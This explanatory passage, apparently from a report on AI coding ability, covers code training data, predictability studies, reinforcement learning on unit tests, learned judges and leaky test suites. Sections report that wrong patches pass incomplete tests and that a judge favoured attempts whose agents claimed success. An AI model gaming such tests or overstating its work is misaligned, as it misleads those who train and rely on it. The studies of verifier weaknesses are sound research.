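Programmers often copy code, so there is less distinct public code than the total suggests. Lozhkov and colleagues split each file into runs of five consecutive symbols and compared files by their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs that two files share divided by the number that appear in either. They treated files with a similarity of about 0.7 or more as near-duplicates and kept one, preferring the more popular project. This removed 78% of the Kaggle notebooks. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced the first version of the dataset, reports that removing near-duplicates was important for good results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, even though it left less data to train on.

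Other filters remove auto-generated files, files that mostly hold data, and file types that volunteers judged useless. A virus scanner found malware in 59,442 of 654 million files. None of these steps checks whether the code works or is safe. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) uses The Stack v2 to test a method for finding hidden vulnerabilities and licensing problems in training data.

Licences further reduce the supply for model developers who respect them. GitHub's records gave no licence for 97% of the projects in the archive, so Lozhkov and colleagues searched the files for licences. They excluded commercial code and code under licences that require anyone who reuses it to share their version on the same terms. They kept code with no licence, which the first version of The Stack had left out. They also removed 22,066 files at the request of 91 users and organisations. Software Heritage asks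 anyone who trains on its archive to identify the data exactly, let authors opt out first where possible, and release the model under an open licence, which companies that keep their models secret cannot do.

### Answers to the exam

The features that make the public record of code useful for training also put benchmark answers in the training data. The solutions to SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed, which may explain why frontier models could reproduce some of them in OpenAI's tests. Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed files that contained problems or solutions from five known benchmarks, but SWE-bench was not among the five.

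Developers cannot catch every leak this way. A solution may appear in a tutorial, a blog post or a slightly altered copy, and Lozhkov and colleagues did not apply the check to documentation. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) describes a search for overlap between 83 software engineering benchmarks and 46 million Python, Java, C and C++ files from the first StarCoder's training data. Because there were so many files, software picked out suspicious pairs for people to examine. The search was possible only because BigCode published its data. With most commercial models, outsiders can only test whether the model reproduces an answer, but a model may benefit from training on a solution it cannot reproduce.

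Contamination is a less plausible explanation for strong results on private projects, or on tasks that engineers wrote after a model finished training, than for high scores on SWE-bench.

### Code that models wrote

Models now write a fast-growing share of public code. The 2026 edition of GitHub's report counts 34.3 billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in the year to September, more than three times as many as two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) gives monthly totals of 1.4 billion commits for April and 7.4 billion for September. Over the six months to September, the share of pull requests started by agents rose from 17% to more than 40%.

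This code isn't necessarily bad training material. *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks in September, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. Kojic and colleagues found that synthetic code usefully supplemented raw code, especially for smaller models. But a merge is weaker evidence of quality if the reviewer was also a model or barely looked at the code. A model that trains on such code may also learn the habits and mistakes of earlier models. If so, the growth in commits adds much less variety than the totals suggest.

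Developers will find it hard to separate code written by people from code written by models. Lozhkov and colleagues identified bots in issue discussions by looking for keywords in usernames, a check that would miss an agent working through a programmer's own account. The first StarCoder's data came from GitHub repositories from 2015 to 2022, before coding agents were in common use. Developers who want code written by people can use archives from that period, but these contain nothing about software libraries that appeared later.

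## Why code is easier to predict than prose

About ten years before coding agents existed, researchers measured how repetitive code is and found it more regular than prose. The usual explanation for models' strength at coding is that they should learn such regular patterns quickly. It is less clear from the measurements whether the regularity comes from the rules of programming languages or the habits of programmers. A text can also be easy to predict on average and still hard to write correctly.

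### Bits and choices

Cross-entropy, the average surprise that pretraining reduces, is the usual measure of predictability. For a text of *n* tokens it is

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model reads the four tokens of `return width * height` and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/2 and 1/2. The surprises are 2, 4, 1 and 1 bits, which add up to 8, so the cross-entropy is 2 bits per token.

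Raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity, which here is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from four equally likely ones. Each bit less halves the perplexity, so a gap of three bits between two texts is a factor of 8, and a gap of four bits is a factor of 16.

Measured predictability depends on the model as well as the text, so a fair comparison of code and prose must use the same kind of model and a similar amount of training text for each.

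### Grammar or habit

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) proposed that people write code much as they speak, in simple and repetitive ways, even though programming languages allow more complex and varied code. The paper used n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training text. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for example, such a model gives `;i++){` a high probability.

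Hindle and colleagues (2012) trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it, on ten Java projects with the comments removed and on an English collection of general prose and classic books. They trained on 90% of the lines and tested on the rest, over ten different splits. English took about 10 bits per token without context and just under 8 with it. Java took far fewer, with some projects below 2 bits. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, put the gap for such models at 3 to 4 bits, which makes code 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

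Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java is easier to predict than English only because its grammar is much simpler. If so, they reasoned, a model trained on one Java project should do equally well on another. For each of the ten projects, models trained on the other nine always did worse than a model trained on the project itself. Each project therefore has habits of its own, such as its names and the order in which it makes certain calls. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between Java and English comes from grammar, because a model could do worse on an unfamiliar project and still predict it far better than English.

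In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) compared 13 to 19 million tokens in each of five programming languages with about 17 million each in English, German and Spanish. Every programming language was more predictable than every natural one, both with n-gram models and with a small neural network. The researchers then deleted the tokens that mainly serve grammar, which were keywords, operators and punctuation in code, and punctuation and words such as articles, conjunctions and pronouns in English. The gap between code and English grew, whereas it should have shrunk if grammar made code predictable. The table shows how many bits easier a typical token was to predict than one in English, measured with the neural network.

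| Language | All tokens | Names and other content words only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Ruby | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| C | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Haskell | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Clojure | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The network's limited vocabulary may exaggerate these numbers. It treated every word outside the 75,000 most frequent as the same "unknown" word, and programmers invent many names. So the team also counted how often two- and three-word sequences recurred, which needs no such limit, and code was again more repetitive than English.

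In another of their tests, grammar explained more of the gap. They took English sentences that linguists had parsed by hand and Java files that software had parsed, and added labels for the grammatical structure, so that the model read the label for a noun phrase, for instance, before the words in it. They measured only how predictable the words were, not the labels. With the larger of their two neural networks, the gap between English and Java was 3.4 bits without the labels and 0.8 to 0.9 bits with them. This means code was about ten times as predictable as English without the labels and a little under twice as predictable with them. Casalnuovo and colleagues conclude that grammar explains some of the difference but not all of it. By this test it explains about three quarters, although the labels may also reveal something about the meaning of an English sentence, such as that a verb in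 the past tense comes next.

The rest of the gap could come from people choosing familiar phrases when writing takes effort or a misreading would have serious consequences. The 2018 study found that American statutes and cooking recipes were only slightly more than one bit harder to predict than Java, and that essays by learners of English fell between ordinary English and Java. But a narrow range of subjects, such as cooking in the recipes, could also make text easier to predict.

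Most programmers strongly prefer `i = i+1` to `i = 1+i`, although the two are equivalent to a computer. In 2019, Casalnuovo and colleagues studied such preferences by rewriting Java and Python expressions without changing what they do, for example by swapping the two sides, adding unnecessary parentheses or shuffling variable names. A model trained on other projects generally found the rewritten versions less probable than the originals, and Java programmers choosing between two equivalent versions tended to prefer the one the model rated as more common. This is the best evidence that habit matters, because grammar allowed both versions. Because of these habits, a model learning from code tends to see the same computation written the same way wherever it occurs.

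### Where the uncertainty sits

Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, argue that the gap between code and English is smaller than first reported. When they removed the syntax tokens, code was only slightly more predictable than English. They also found that technical English from Stack Overflow discussions was about as repetitive as code, which suggests that part of the original gap came from comparing single Java projects with books by authors as different as Saint Augustine and Oscar Wilde. Casalnuovo and colleagues (2019) attribute the conflicting results to method, because their own comparison also removed the equivalent words from English.

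Brackets, semicolons and keywords make code much more predictable on average, but they have little to do with what a particular program does. This matters for language models because the programmer's decisions are mostly in the names and calls. Some of those are predictable too. Rahman and colleagues found that calls to Java's standard library were much more predictable than English, because programs open and close a file in the same way whatever their purpose.

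Function calls in general are harder to predict. In *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion*, Weyssow, Sahraoui and colleagues (2020) reduced more than 14,000 Java projects to sequences of function names, trained n-gram models on them, and tested the models on 20 other projects. Cross-entropy was much higher than in the 2012 study. Much of the difficulty came from names that never appeared in the training data. Of the 3.1 million distinct names that did appear, only about 7% occurred at least 20 times. Splitting names such as `convertDateToString` into words made the sequences considerably easier to predict. Current models also read long names in pieces, so they probably have less difficulty with new names than the n-gram models did.

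This may help explain Yang and colleagues' conclusion that code needs more training data than prose despite its regularity. A model could learn the brackets and keywords from a small sample but still need a very large one to learn the names and calls.

Recent work also points to names as a source of uncertainty. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses n-gram models to compare code written by people with code written by three language models. ChatGPT's Python was less predictable than human Python, with a cross-entropy of 5.26 against 5.06. But once the comparison ignored differences between names, human code was the least predictable in every programming language tested, which suggests that people vary the structure of their programs more than models do.

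*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranks programming languages by how well 18 neural models predict them. Shell, the language of terminal commands, was the hardest to predict for all 18, and Python ranked between eighth and tenth most predictable for every model. Coding agents nevertheless succeed in both languages, which suggests that predictability doesn't determine how well models program.

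Prose has also become more predictable as models have improved. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that the uncertainty of modern models keeps falling as they read more of a text, with no sign of levelling off, and that they predict a growing number of tokens with near certainty. The 3-to-4-bit gap comes from models that looked back only a few tokens, so it may not hold for current ones. None of these three recent studies directly compares code and prose.

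### What formal rules give a learner

Every valid line of a program has one grammatical structure. The English sentence "They saw the building with a telescope" has two, because either the people or the building may have the telescope, and a reader needs context to choose. A model can learn the structure of code from the tokens alone. In the 2018 experiment with parsed text, the larger network predicted 23.4% of the Java tokens with complete certainty, compared with about 5% of the English ones. Most of these certain tokens were brackets and dots.

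Because a programming language's grammar rules are exact, software can also enforce them while a model writes, by ruling out every next token that would break them. This technique, called grammar-constrained generation, guarantees that the program will parse, but it can't prevent a program that parses and does the wrong thing, such as SWE-Llama's patch for Sphinx.

Names in code are explicit. Scope rules determine which variable a name refers to, and the programmer has to spell it the same way every time, whereas in English "it" may refer to any of several things and good writers vary their words. A model can therefore often find the next token earlier in the same file. Casalnuovo and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a cache, which gives extra weight to sequences that occurred in the last 5,000 tokens. The cache lowered the cross-entropy of Java by about 1.25 bits and that of Clojure by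 2, but it did not help with ordinary English. It lowered the cross-entropy of American statutes by more than a bit, perhaps because laws also define terms and refer back to them. Today's models can copy from their context in much the same way, provided that it includes the relevant files.

A type specifies what kind of value a name stands for, and so which operations make sense. If `file` is a Java file object, only the functions that Java defines for such objects can follow `file.`, and a code editor can list them. Weyssow and colleagues measured how much this narrows the choice in Eclipse, a widely used Java editor that lists the permitted functions alphabetically. On ten projects, the right function was among the first ten between 20% and 60% of the time. When they reordered the list with a model trained on call sequences from other projects, that share rose in nine of the ten projects,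 in the best case from 40% to 87%. The exception was a tiny project with only 128 calls. So types eliminate many wrong answers, and learning from other programs helps considerably in choosing among the rest. Python doesn't require programmers to declare types, and models are good at it, so declared types can't be essential.

Running a program settles what it means, whereas two readers may disagree about the meaning of a paragraph. C is a partial exception because it leaves the effect of some constructs undefined, and different compilers may treat them differently. Fixed meaning makes the examples a model learns from consistent. When a notebook shows code and its output, a computer produced that output by following the rules exactly. Developers can also run code to produce new exercises with reliable answers. But a model doesn't run code during pretraining, so it benefits only where the text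 records the result.

These properties reinforce one another, and none of the studies above separates their effects.

### Predictable code and correct code

A program tolerates far fewer errors than an essay. Suppose each token a model writes has an independent 99.9% chance of being acceptable, and each line has ten tokens. A 15-line fix, the median in SWE-bench, would be right 86% of the time, and a 471-line change, the median in ExpertCrowd-SWE, less than 1% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and many programs can solve the same problem. But they suggest that low average surprise alone can't explain how models complete long tasks, and that models must also find and fix their mistakes.

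The average also gives every token the same weight. In `if size <= limit:`, the colon is almost certain, but the choice between `<=` and `<` decides whether the program handles the boundary case correctly. A model can predict nearly all of a program's tokens and still miss the few that determine its result.

Some of those tokens depend on code far away. A function call, for example, has to match a definition that may be in another file, with the right arguments in the right order. The n-gram models of 2012 gained almost nothing from looking back more than three or four tokens, which shows how much regularity is local, but counting short sequences can't detect longer connections. A model can also fail with the right code in view, as SWE-Llama did on the Sphinx bug.

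Predictability is somewhat related to correctness. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn et al., 2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy. For fixes that deleted at most two lines in a file, buggy lines were less predictable than other lines, with a cross-entropy 1.67 to 1.80 bits higher under a cache model. Including fixes of up to 30 lines reduced the difference to 0.80 to 0.84 bits, possibly because large fixes also delete correct lines. The replacement lines were more predictable than the buggy ones. In Facebook's toolkit for Android, for example, a programmer had wrongly reset a variable to `null`. The fix used a pattern that already appeared twice in the same file, and it lowered the line's cross-entropy from 6.07 to 1.95 bits.

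Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) later got a similar result in *CODEBERT-NT* with a neural model trained on millions of projects. They hid one token at a time, checked how well the model could restore it, and used the results to rank the lines of 2,510 buggy program versions from 40 projects. This ranking was better than a random order or one based on line complexity, and slightly better than one from n-gram models trained on the same project.

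If the usual way of writing something is more often the right way, learning to predict code should also teach a model something about writing it correctly, but the effect is modest. Ray and colleagues' data had about 660 unchanged lines for every buggy one, so most lines that were hard to predict were harmless. When they ranked lines only by how hard they were to predict and checked the top 5%, they did only 17% better than chance at finding bugs. They did more than twice as well as chance when they compared each line with others of the same type and considered which types had contained bugs before.

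Surprise also fails to flag mistakes that look normal. In one of the ten projects, a developer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. Correcting the line made it less predictable to the model, raising its cross-entropy by 5.75 bits. Language models may be especially prone to this kind of error because they tend to write what is probable. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) mentions research in which model-written code had more uniform perplexity than human-written code. If so, surprising lines would be a weaker guide to bugs in model-written code.

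## How unit tests become a training reward

Pretraining teaches a model to write likely code, and reinforcement learning on unit tests then rewards it for code that passes. Most public evidence on how well this works comes from open models. In that evidence, the training improves a model a great deal, but only on tasks it can already solve some of the time.

### One training step

Agentica and Together AI released DeepSWE-Preview, a model with 32 billion weights, in July 2025. (It is not the DeepSWE benchmark mentioned earlier.) *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes how the team trained it. They started from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and never gave it an example solution. The training tasks were 4,500 repairs in public Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench Verified.

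Each training step uses 64 tasks, and the model attempts each one eight times, for a total of 512 attempts. The training software starts a separate container for each attempt. A container is an isolated environment that holds the project's files from before the repair, along with the other software the project needs. The agent receives a description of the bug and four tools: a shell, a search command, a file editor and a command for submitting its work. It then works in a loop like SWE-agent's, for at most 100 actions.

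Once the agent submits, the software runs the project's tests. The reward is 1 if every selected fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. If the Sphinx bug were a training task, SWE-Llama's patch would earn 0, the same as a patch to the wrong file. SWE-bench's own grading allows 30 minutes, but the shorter limit cuts the cost of running an attempt's environment to about a sixth. It would also rule out most tests that involve training a machine learning model.

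The training algorithm then updates the weights to favour the successful attempts over the failed ones. It counts only the tokens the model produced, since the rest of the record is tool output. It also ignores any attempt that ran out of steps, context or time. Otherwise an agent that happened to write a correct patch and then kept making pointless changes would be rewarded for the whole attempt. When the team trained a smaller model without this filter, its training reward collapsed.

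After about 200 steps, or roughly 100,000 attempts, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. Training took six days on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running so many containers crashed the container software on a single machine, so the team had to spread the work over a cluster with more than 1,000 processor cores.

### Comparing attempts with each other

The update uses a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to go. GRPO takes that expectation from the other attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt *i* is

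Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Every token in an attempt gets the attempt's advantage, so a useful search and a pointless one in the same successful run receive equal credit. For each token, training maximises

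min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, which stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once. The original method also penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

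If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although the team has paid for eight containers. If the model passes each attempt with probability *q*, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. That is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

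Larger groups help with hard tasks. *DeepSeekMath* describes sampling 64 answers to each question, which would raise the 8% to 47%. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than in other methods, because it calculates an attempt's advantage only by comparing it with the others in its group. Large groups are practical when an attempt is a page of mathematics, but much less so when it is an hour of work in a container.

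Developers therefore have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. When the DeepSWE-Preview team trained the model on tasks from two other collections instead, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, it failed every attempt at many of them and improved little. The team thinks the original tasks worked better because enough of them were within the model's reach. Training on test results could build on the 23% success rate that Qwen3-32B started with, but that initial ability came from earlier training.

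As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update depend on how hard the task is. A lone pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas each pass in an evenly split group gets only +1. DeepSWE-Preview removes the division and compares each attempt with the average of the others. In the example with two passes, a pass then gets +0.86 and a failure gets −0.29.

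### From short programs to whole projects

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of test results as a reward for language models back to CodeRL (2022), which used graded penalties for failing programs and a second model that learned to estimate the reward. RLEF (2024) extended the idea to several rounds, so the model could revise a program after receiving the results of running it. Both systems wrote small, self-contained programs. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method was hard to apply to real software projects because running them took substantial resources and few came with a working environment.

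Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, computed the reward without running the code. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, filtered it down to about 11 million pull requests, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files and wrote an edit. If the edit was in the wrong format, the reward was −1. Otherwise the reward was between 0 and 1, based on how closely the text of the edit matched the patch the project had accepted. Training covered about 820,000 attempts, eight times as many as for DeepSWE-Preview.

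Similarity is a rough substitute for correctness. SWE-Llama's nearly correct patch for Sphinx would probably have scored well, whereas a correct repair written differently could score badly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage other working repairs. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one, so the average reward stayed near zero. The model ended up worse at repairs.

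The trained model, Llama3-SWE-RL, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but only by generating 500 patches for each problem and choosing one with the help of tests it had written. When each model was given the right files and a single attempt, the original Llama model solved 5.4% of the problems and the trained one 34.8%. Much of that gain probably came from learning the edit format, because the original model produced a correctly formatted edit only 12% of the time and the trained one 96%. A version fine-tuned on example repairs with supervised learning was just as good at the format and solved 29.6%. The remaining gap of about five points is a better estimate of what the reward added, although the two versions also had different training data.

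Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, used tests to select training examples rather than as a reward. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt their tasks, kept 3,321 runs that passed, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model to imitate them. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 34.4%. DeepSWE-Preview, trained on tasks from the same collection by reinforcement learning alone, averaged 42.2% over sixteen runs. The DeepSWE team also tried reinforcement learning on models that had first been trained to imitate Claude, but those models stopped improving after about 100 steps.

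Further attempts at the same problem raise the score without more training. DeepSWE-Preview solved 71.0% of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts, but getting a working patch also requires knowing which attempt to keep. The team combined two methods of choosing. One model wrote new tests for the bug and counted how many each patch passed, while another read the record of each attempt and estimated whether it had succeeded. Together they picked a correct patch for 59.0% of the problems from sixteen attempts and 57.9% from eight.

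Neither method is reliable by itself. With 26 attempts by the R2E-Gym model, each method reached only about 43% alone, while the two together reached 51%. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the model-written tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one.

### Making tasks in bulk

A training task needs a project that runs, a description of the problem, and tests that show whether a patch has solved it. Jimenez and colleagues found when they built SWE-bench that few pull requests supply all three. Wei and colleagues could use millions of pull requests because they never had to run the code.

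For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues considered every commit in each project's history. If a commit had no suitable test, a model wrote one that failed before the change and passed after it. A model also wrote the bug report, with the failing tests in its prompt, because reports written from the code changes alone tended to be vague. This produced 8,135 tasks, which the team says is more than 2.5 times as many as relying on GitHub issues would yield. To check the tasks' quality, the team trained one model on 400 successful runs from tasks with real GitHub issues and another on 400 from tasks with model-written reports. The first solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 27.8%.

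Another way to produce tasks is to break working software on purpose. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) took projects whose tests mostly passed, planted a bug, and reran the tests. If the bug made any tests fail, it became a task, and those tests became its fail-to-pass tests. The table compares four ways of planting bugs. The last column shows how a small model with 7 billion weights performed on SWE-bench Verified after learning from up to 507 successful runs on each kind of bug.

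| How the bug is made | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Success after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program alters the code, such as by changing an operator | 40.2% | almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |

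The margins of error in the last column are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the bugs a model added on request look clearly worse. The cheapest method did about as well as reversing real changes. The team also combined bugs from the same file or module, and these combinations broke at least one test 97% of the time.

Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. The $1,360 comes to under three cents per task, but it covers bug reports for only 10,000 of them and excludes the cost of having a model attempt the tasks, which any training requires. Tasks from one project share an environment, so the whole collection takes up 295 gigabytes. The team estimates that a separate environment for each task, as in SWE-bench, would take 50 to 150 terabytes.

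It is less clear whether planted bugs are as useful as real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model trained on SWE-smith's tasks did slightly worse than one trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real bugs. Training on a new, large collection of real tasks raised a 30-billion-weight model from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The R2E-Gym result fits with this, because its underlying code changes were real and only the reports and some tests were synthetic. But realism isn't enough by itself, since SWE-Gym's real tasks gave the DeepSWE-Preview team little improvement.

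*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make planted bugs more realistic by training a model on reversed versions of real bug fixes, instead of asking a general-purpose model to break something. Bugs from two versions of the system were judged more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons. This is a modest improvement, since 50% would mean no difference.

### Rewards compared with examples

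The next table shows how much each kind of training raised the single-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified. The starting rate for SWE-smith is calculated from the gain the paper reports.

| Model | What it learned from | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-SWE-RL, given the right files | Similarity reward | 5.4% | 34.8% |
| R2E-Gym model | Examples that passed tests | 7.0% | 34.4% |
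| SWE-smith model | Examples that passed tests | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Test reward | 23% | 42.2% |
| Scale-SWE, from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Examples of successful work | 22.0% | 64.0% |

The last two models started from almost the same level, and the one that learned from examples finished far ahead. This seems to support Zhao's doubts about how much a pass-or-fail reward can explain, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the two models had different tasks, harnesses and designs. Learning from examples also requires a stronger model to produce them. Reinforcement learning doesn't, so it is the more plausible way for a company to improve a model that is already the best available.

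Tests are also useful when they aren't the reward. R2E-Gym and SWE-smith used them to select which of Claude's runs a model should imitate. Only 36% of SWE-smith's 17,906 attempts to solve a task succeeded, so without the tests, someone would have had to check every run or train the model on many failures.

### Judges instead of tests

Running tests is slow, and the result doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. One alternative is a learned judge, a model that reads a record of the attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge on attempts they had labelled by running the tests. The judge answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers.

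They then trained a coding model with several kinds of reward. When they added the judge's score to the test result, the model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. With only the judge's score, the model improved faster at first but did worse later, probably because some of the scores were wrong.

The GRPO formula helps to explain how a judge can speed up learning. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and the judge gives four of them a score of 0.1 and the other four 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The group now teaches the model something, but the advantages are as large as if half the attempts had really passed. If the judge is wrong about which failures were better, the model learns the wrong lesson at full strength. (Shum and colleagues used a related algorithm.)

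The quality of the judge therefore matters. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one judge as the reward but collapsed with the other, whose scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match the actual rate of success. A model trained with a poorly calibrated judge solved 15.0% of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 30.0% for a model trained on test results.

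Judges can also respond to how an agent describes its work. Jain and colleagues found that the R2E-Gym judge picked a correct patch for 42.8% of problems when given the final patch and the record of how the agent produced it. With only the patch, the share fell to 37.6%, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. The judge paid particular attention to passages in which the agent said that its solution worked.

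Some software tasks have no usable tests. According to Masud and colleagues, developers who train models to summarise code usually reward them for using the same words as a reference summary. Those who train models to find security flaws often rely on labelled examples, because running a program seldom shows reliably whether it is safe. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward wherever they are available and supplementing them with other signals. But test results can mislead, since an incorrect patch may pass an incomplete set of tests.

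### Gains on other tasks

If training on code improved models at everything, it could not explain why they are especially good at code. Wei and colleagues tested Llama3-SWE-RL on five kinds of task it had not trained on, three of which involved programming. Its score for writing short functions rose from 76.2% to 79.9%. Its scores for working out what a program does rose more, from 60.5% to 71.6% when it had to find an input and from 61.9% to 75.5% when it had to predict the output. Its scores for writing code that uses software libraries did not change.

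The other two were mathematics and general knowledge. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. Most of this gain came from presenting answers in the required format. When the team also accepted another common format, the original model scored 70.9%, which leaves a gain of 2.8 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the score rose only from 86.5% to 86.8%. The version that learned from example repairs got worse on several of the five tasks, so reinforcement learning seems to have done less harm to the model's other abilities. But the reward in this experiment was similarity to a real patch, and a model trained on tests may have different results.

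*DeepSeekMath* reports using GRPO to train a model on about 144,000 questions of the kinds found in two mathematics benchmarks. The model also improved on the other mathematics benchmarks tested. In both studies, the clearest gains were on tasks close to the training tasks. Models can be trained on mathematics directly, without relying on gains from code, because a program can check a numerical answer against the known result or verify a formal proof. This may partly explain why models have come so close to experts in mathematics.

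## What passing tests does not show

A test suite checks a program only on the cases that somebody thought to include. SWE-Llama's faulty patch for Sphinx would have counted as correct if no test had checked the output with the setting off. Tests can also reject a program that does everything requested, and they usually don't check some things that users want, such as readable code.

### Wrong code that passes

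Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task are right, and the tests accept all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass. The measured success rate is then 28%, and if training rewards every pass, about 29% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. That share would be only about 2% if 80% of attempts were right, but about two thirds if 5% were. Tests that accept wrong answers therefore do the most harm on tasks that the model can barely solve.

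An acceptance rate of 10% for wrong answers is plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. In one, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, and on at least 25% of tasks from R2E-Gym, the collection on which DeepSWE-Preview trained. These figures count tasks that let at least one wrong patch through, so ordinary wrong patches pass less often. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the survey reports that the original tests accept 15.3% of the answers that a much larger suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of those accepted answers were wrong, because the larger suite also had faults.

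One SWE-bench Verified case concerns the Django function that escapes special characters in text. *Probe to Generate* (2026) points out that another function, `urlize()`, reverses the escaping before it processes web links, so changing the escape format affects it too. The project's tests check only the escaped text, so a patch that changes the escaping function and ignores `urlize()` passes them all.

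*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the software that reads the test results. These changes exposed 169 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes and changed 11 of the leaderboard's 45 rankings.

### What leaky tests do to training

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes test errors with two separate rates. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept, and ρ⁻ the share of right attempts that they reject. A wrong attempt then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the right one is ahead by

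J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In the example above, J is 0.9. If the tests also rejected 30% of right attempts, it would be 0.6. GRPO compares attempts at the same task with one another, so the model can learn only from the difference that J measures. In theory, a model learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation match the theory, except that, at the same J, accepting wrong code does more harm than rejecting right code.

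That theory assumes random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) created such errors by flipping test results during training, then evaluated the model with the correct tests. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of results for whole groups of attempts lowered the model's score by less than two points, while flipping 10% of results for individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

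A gap in a real test suite lets the same wrong program through every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect by training a model of 1.5 billion weights on 250 MBPP problems in two ways, changing only the tests that determined the reward. One used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem.

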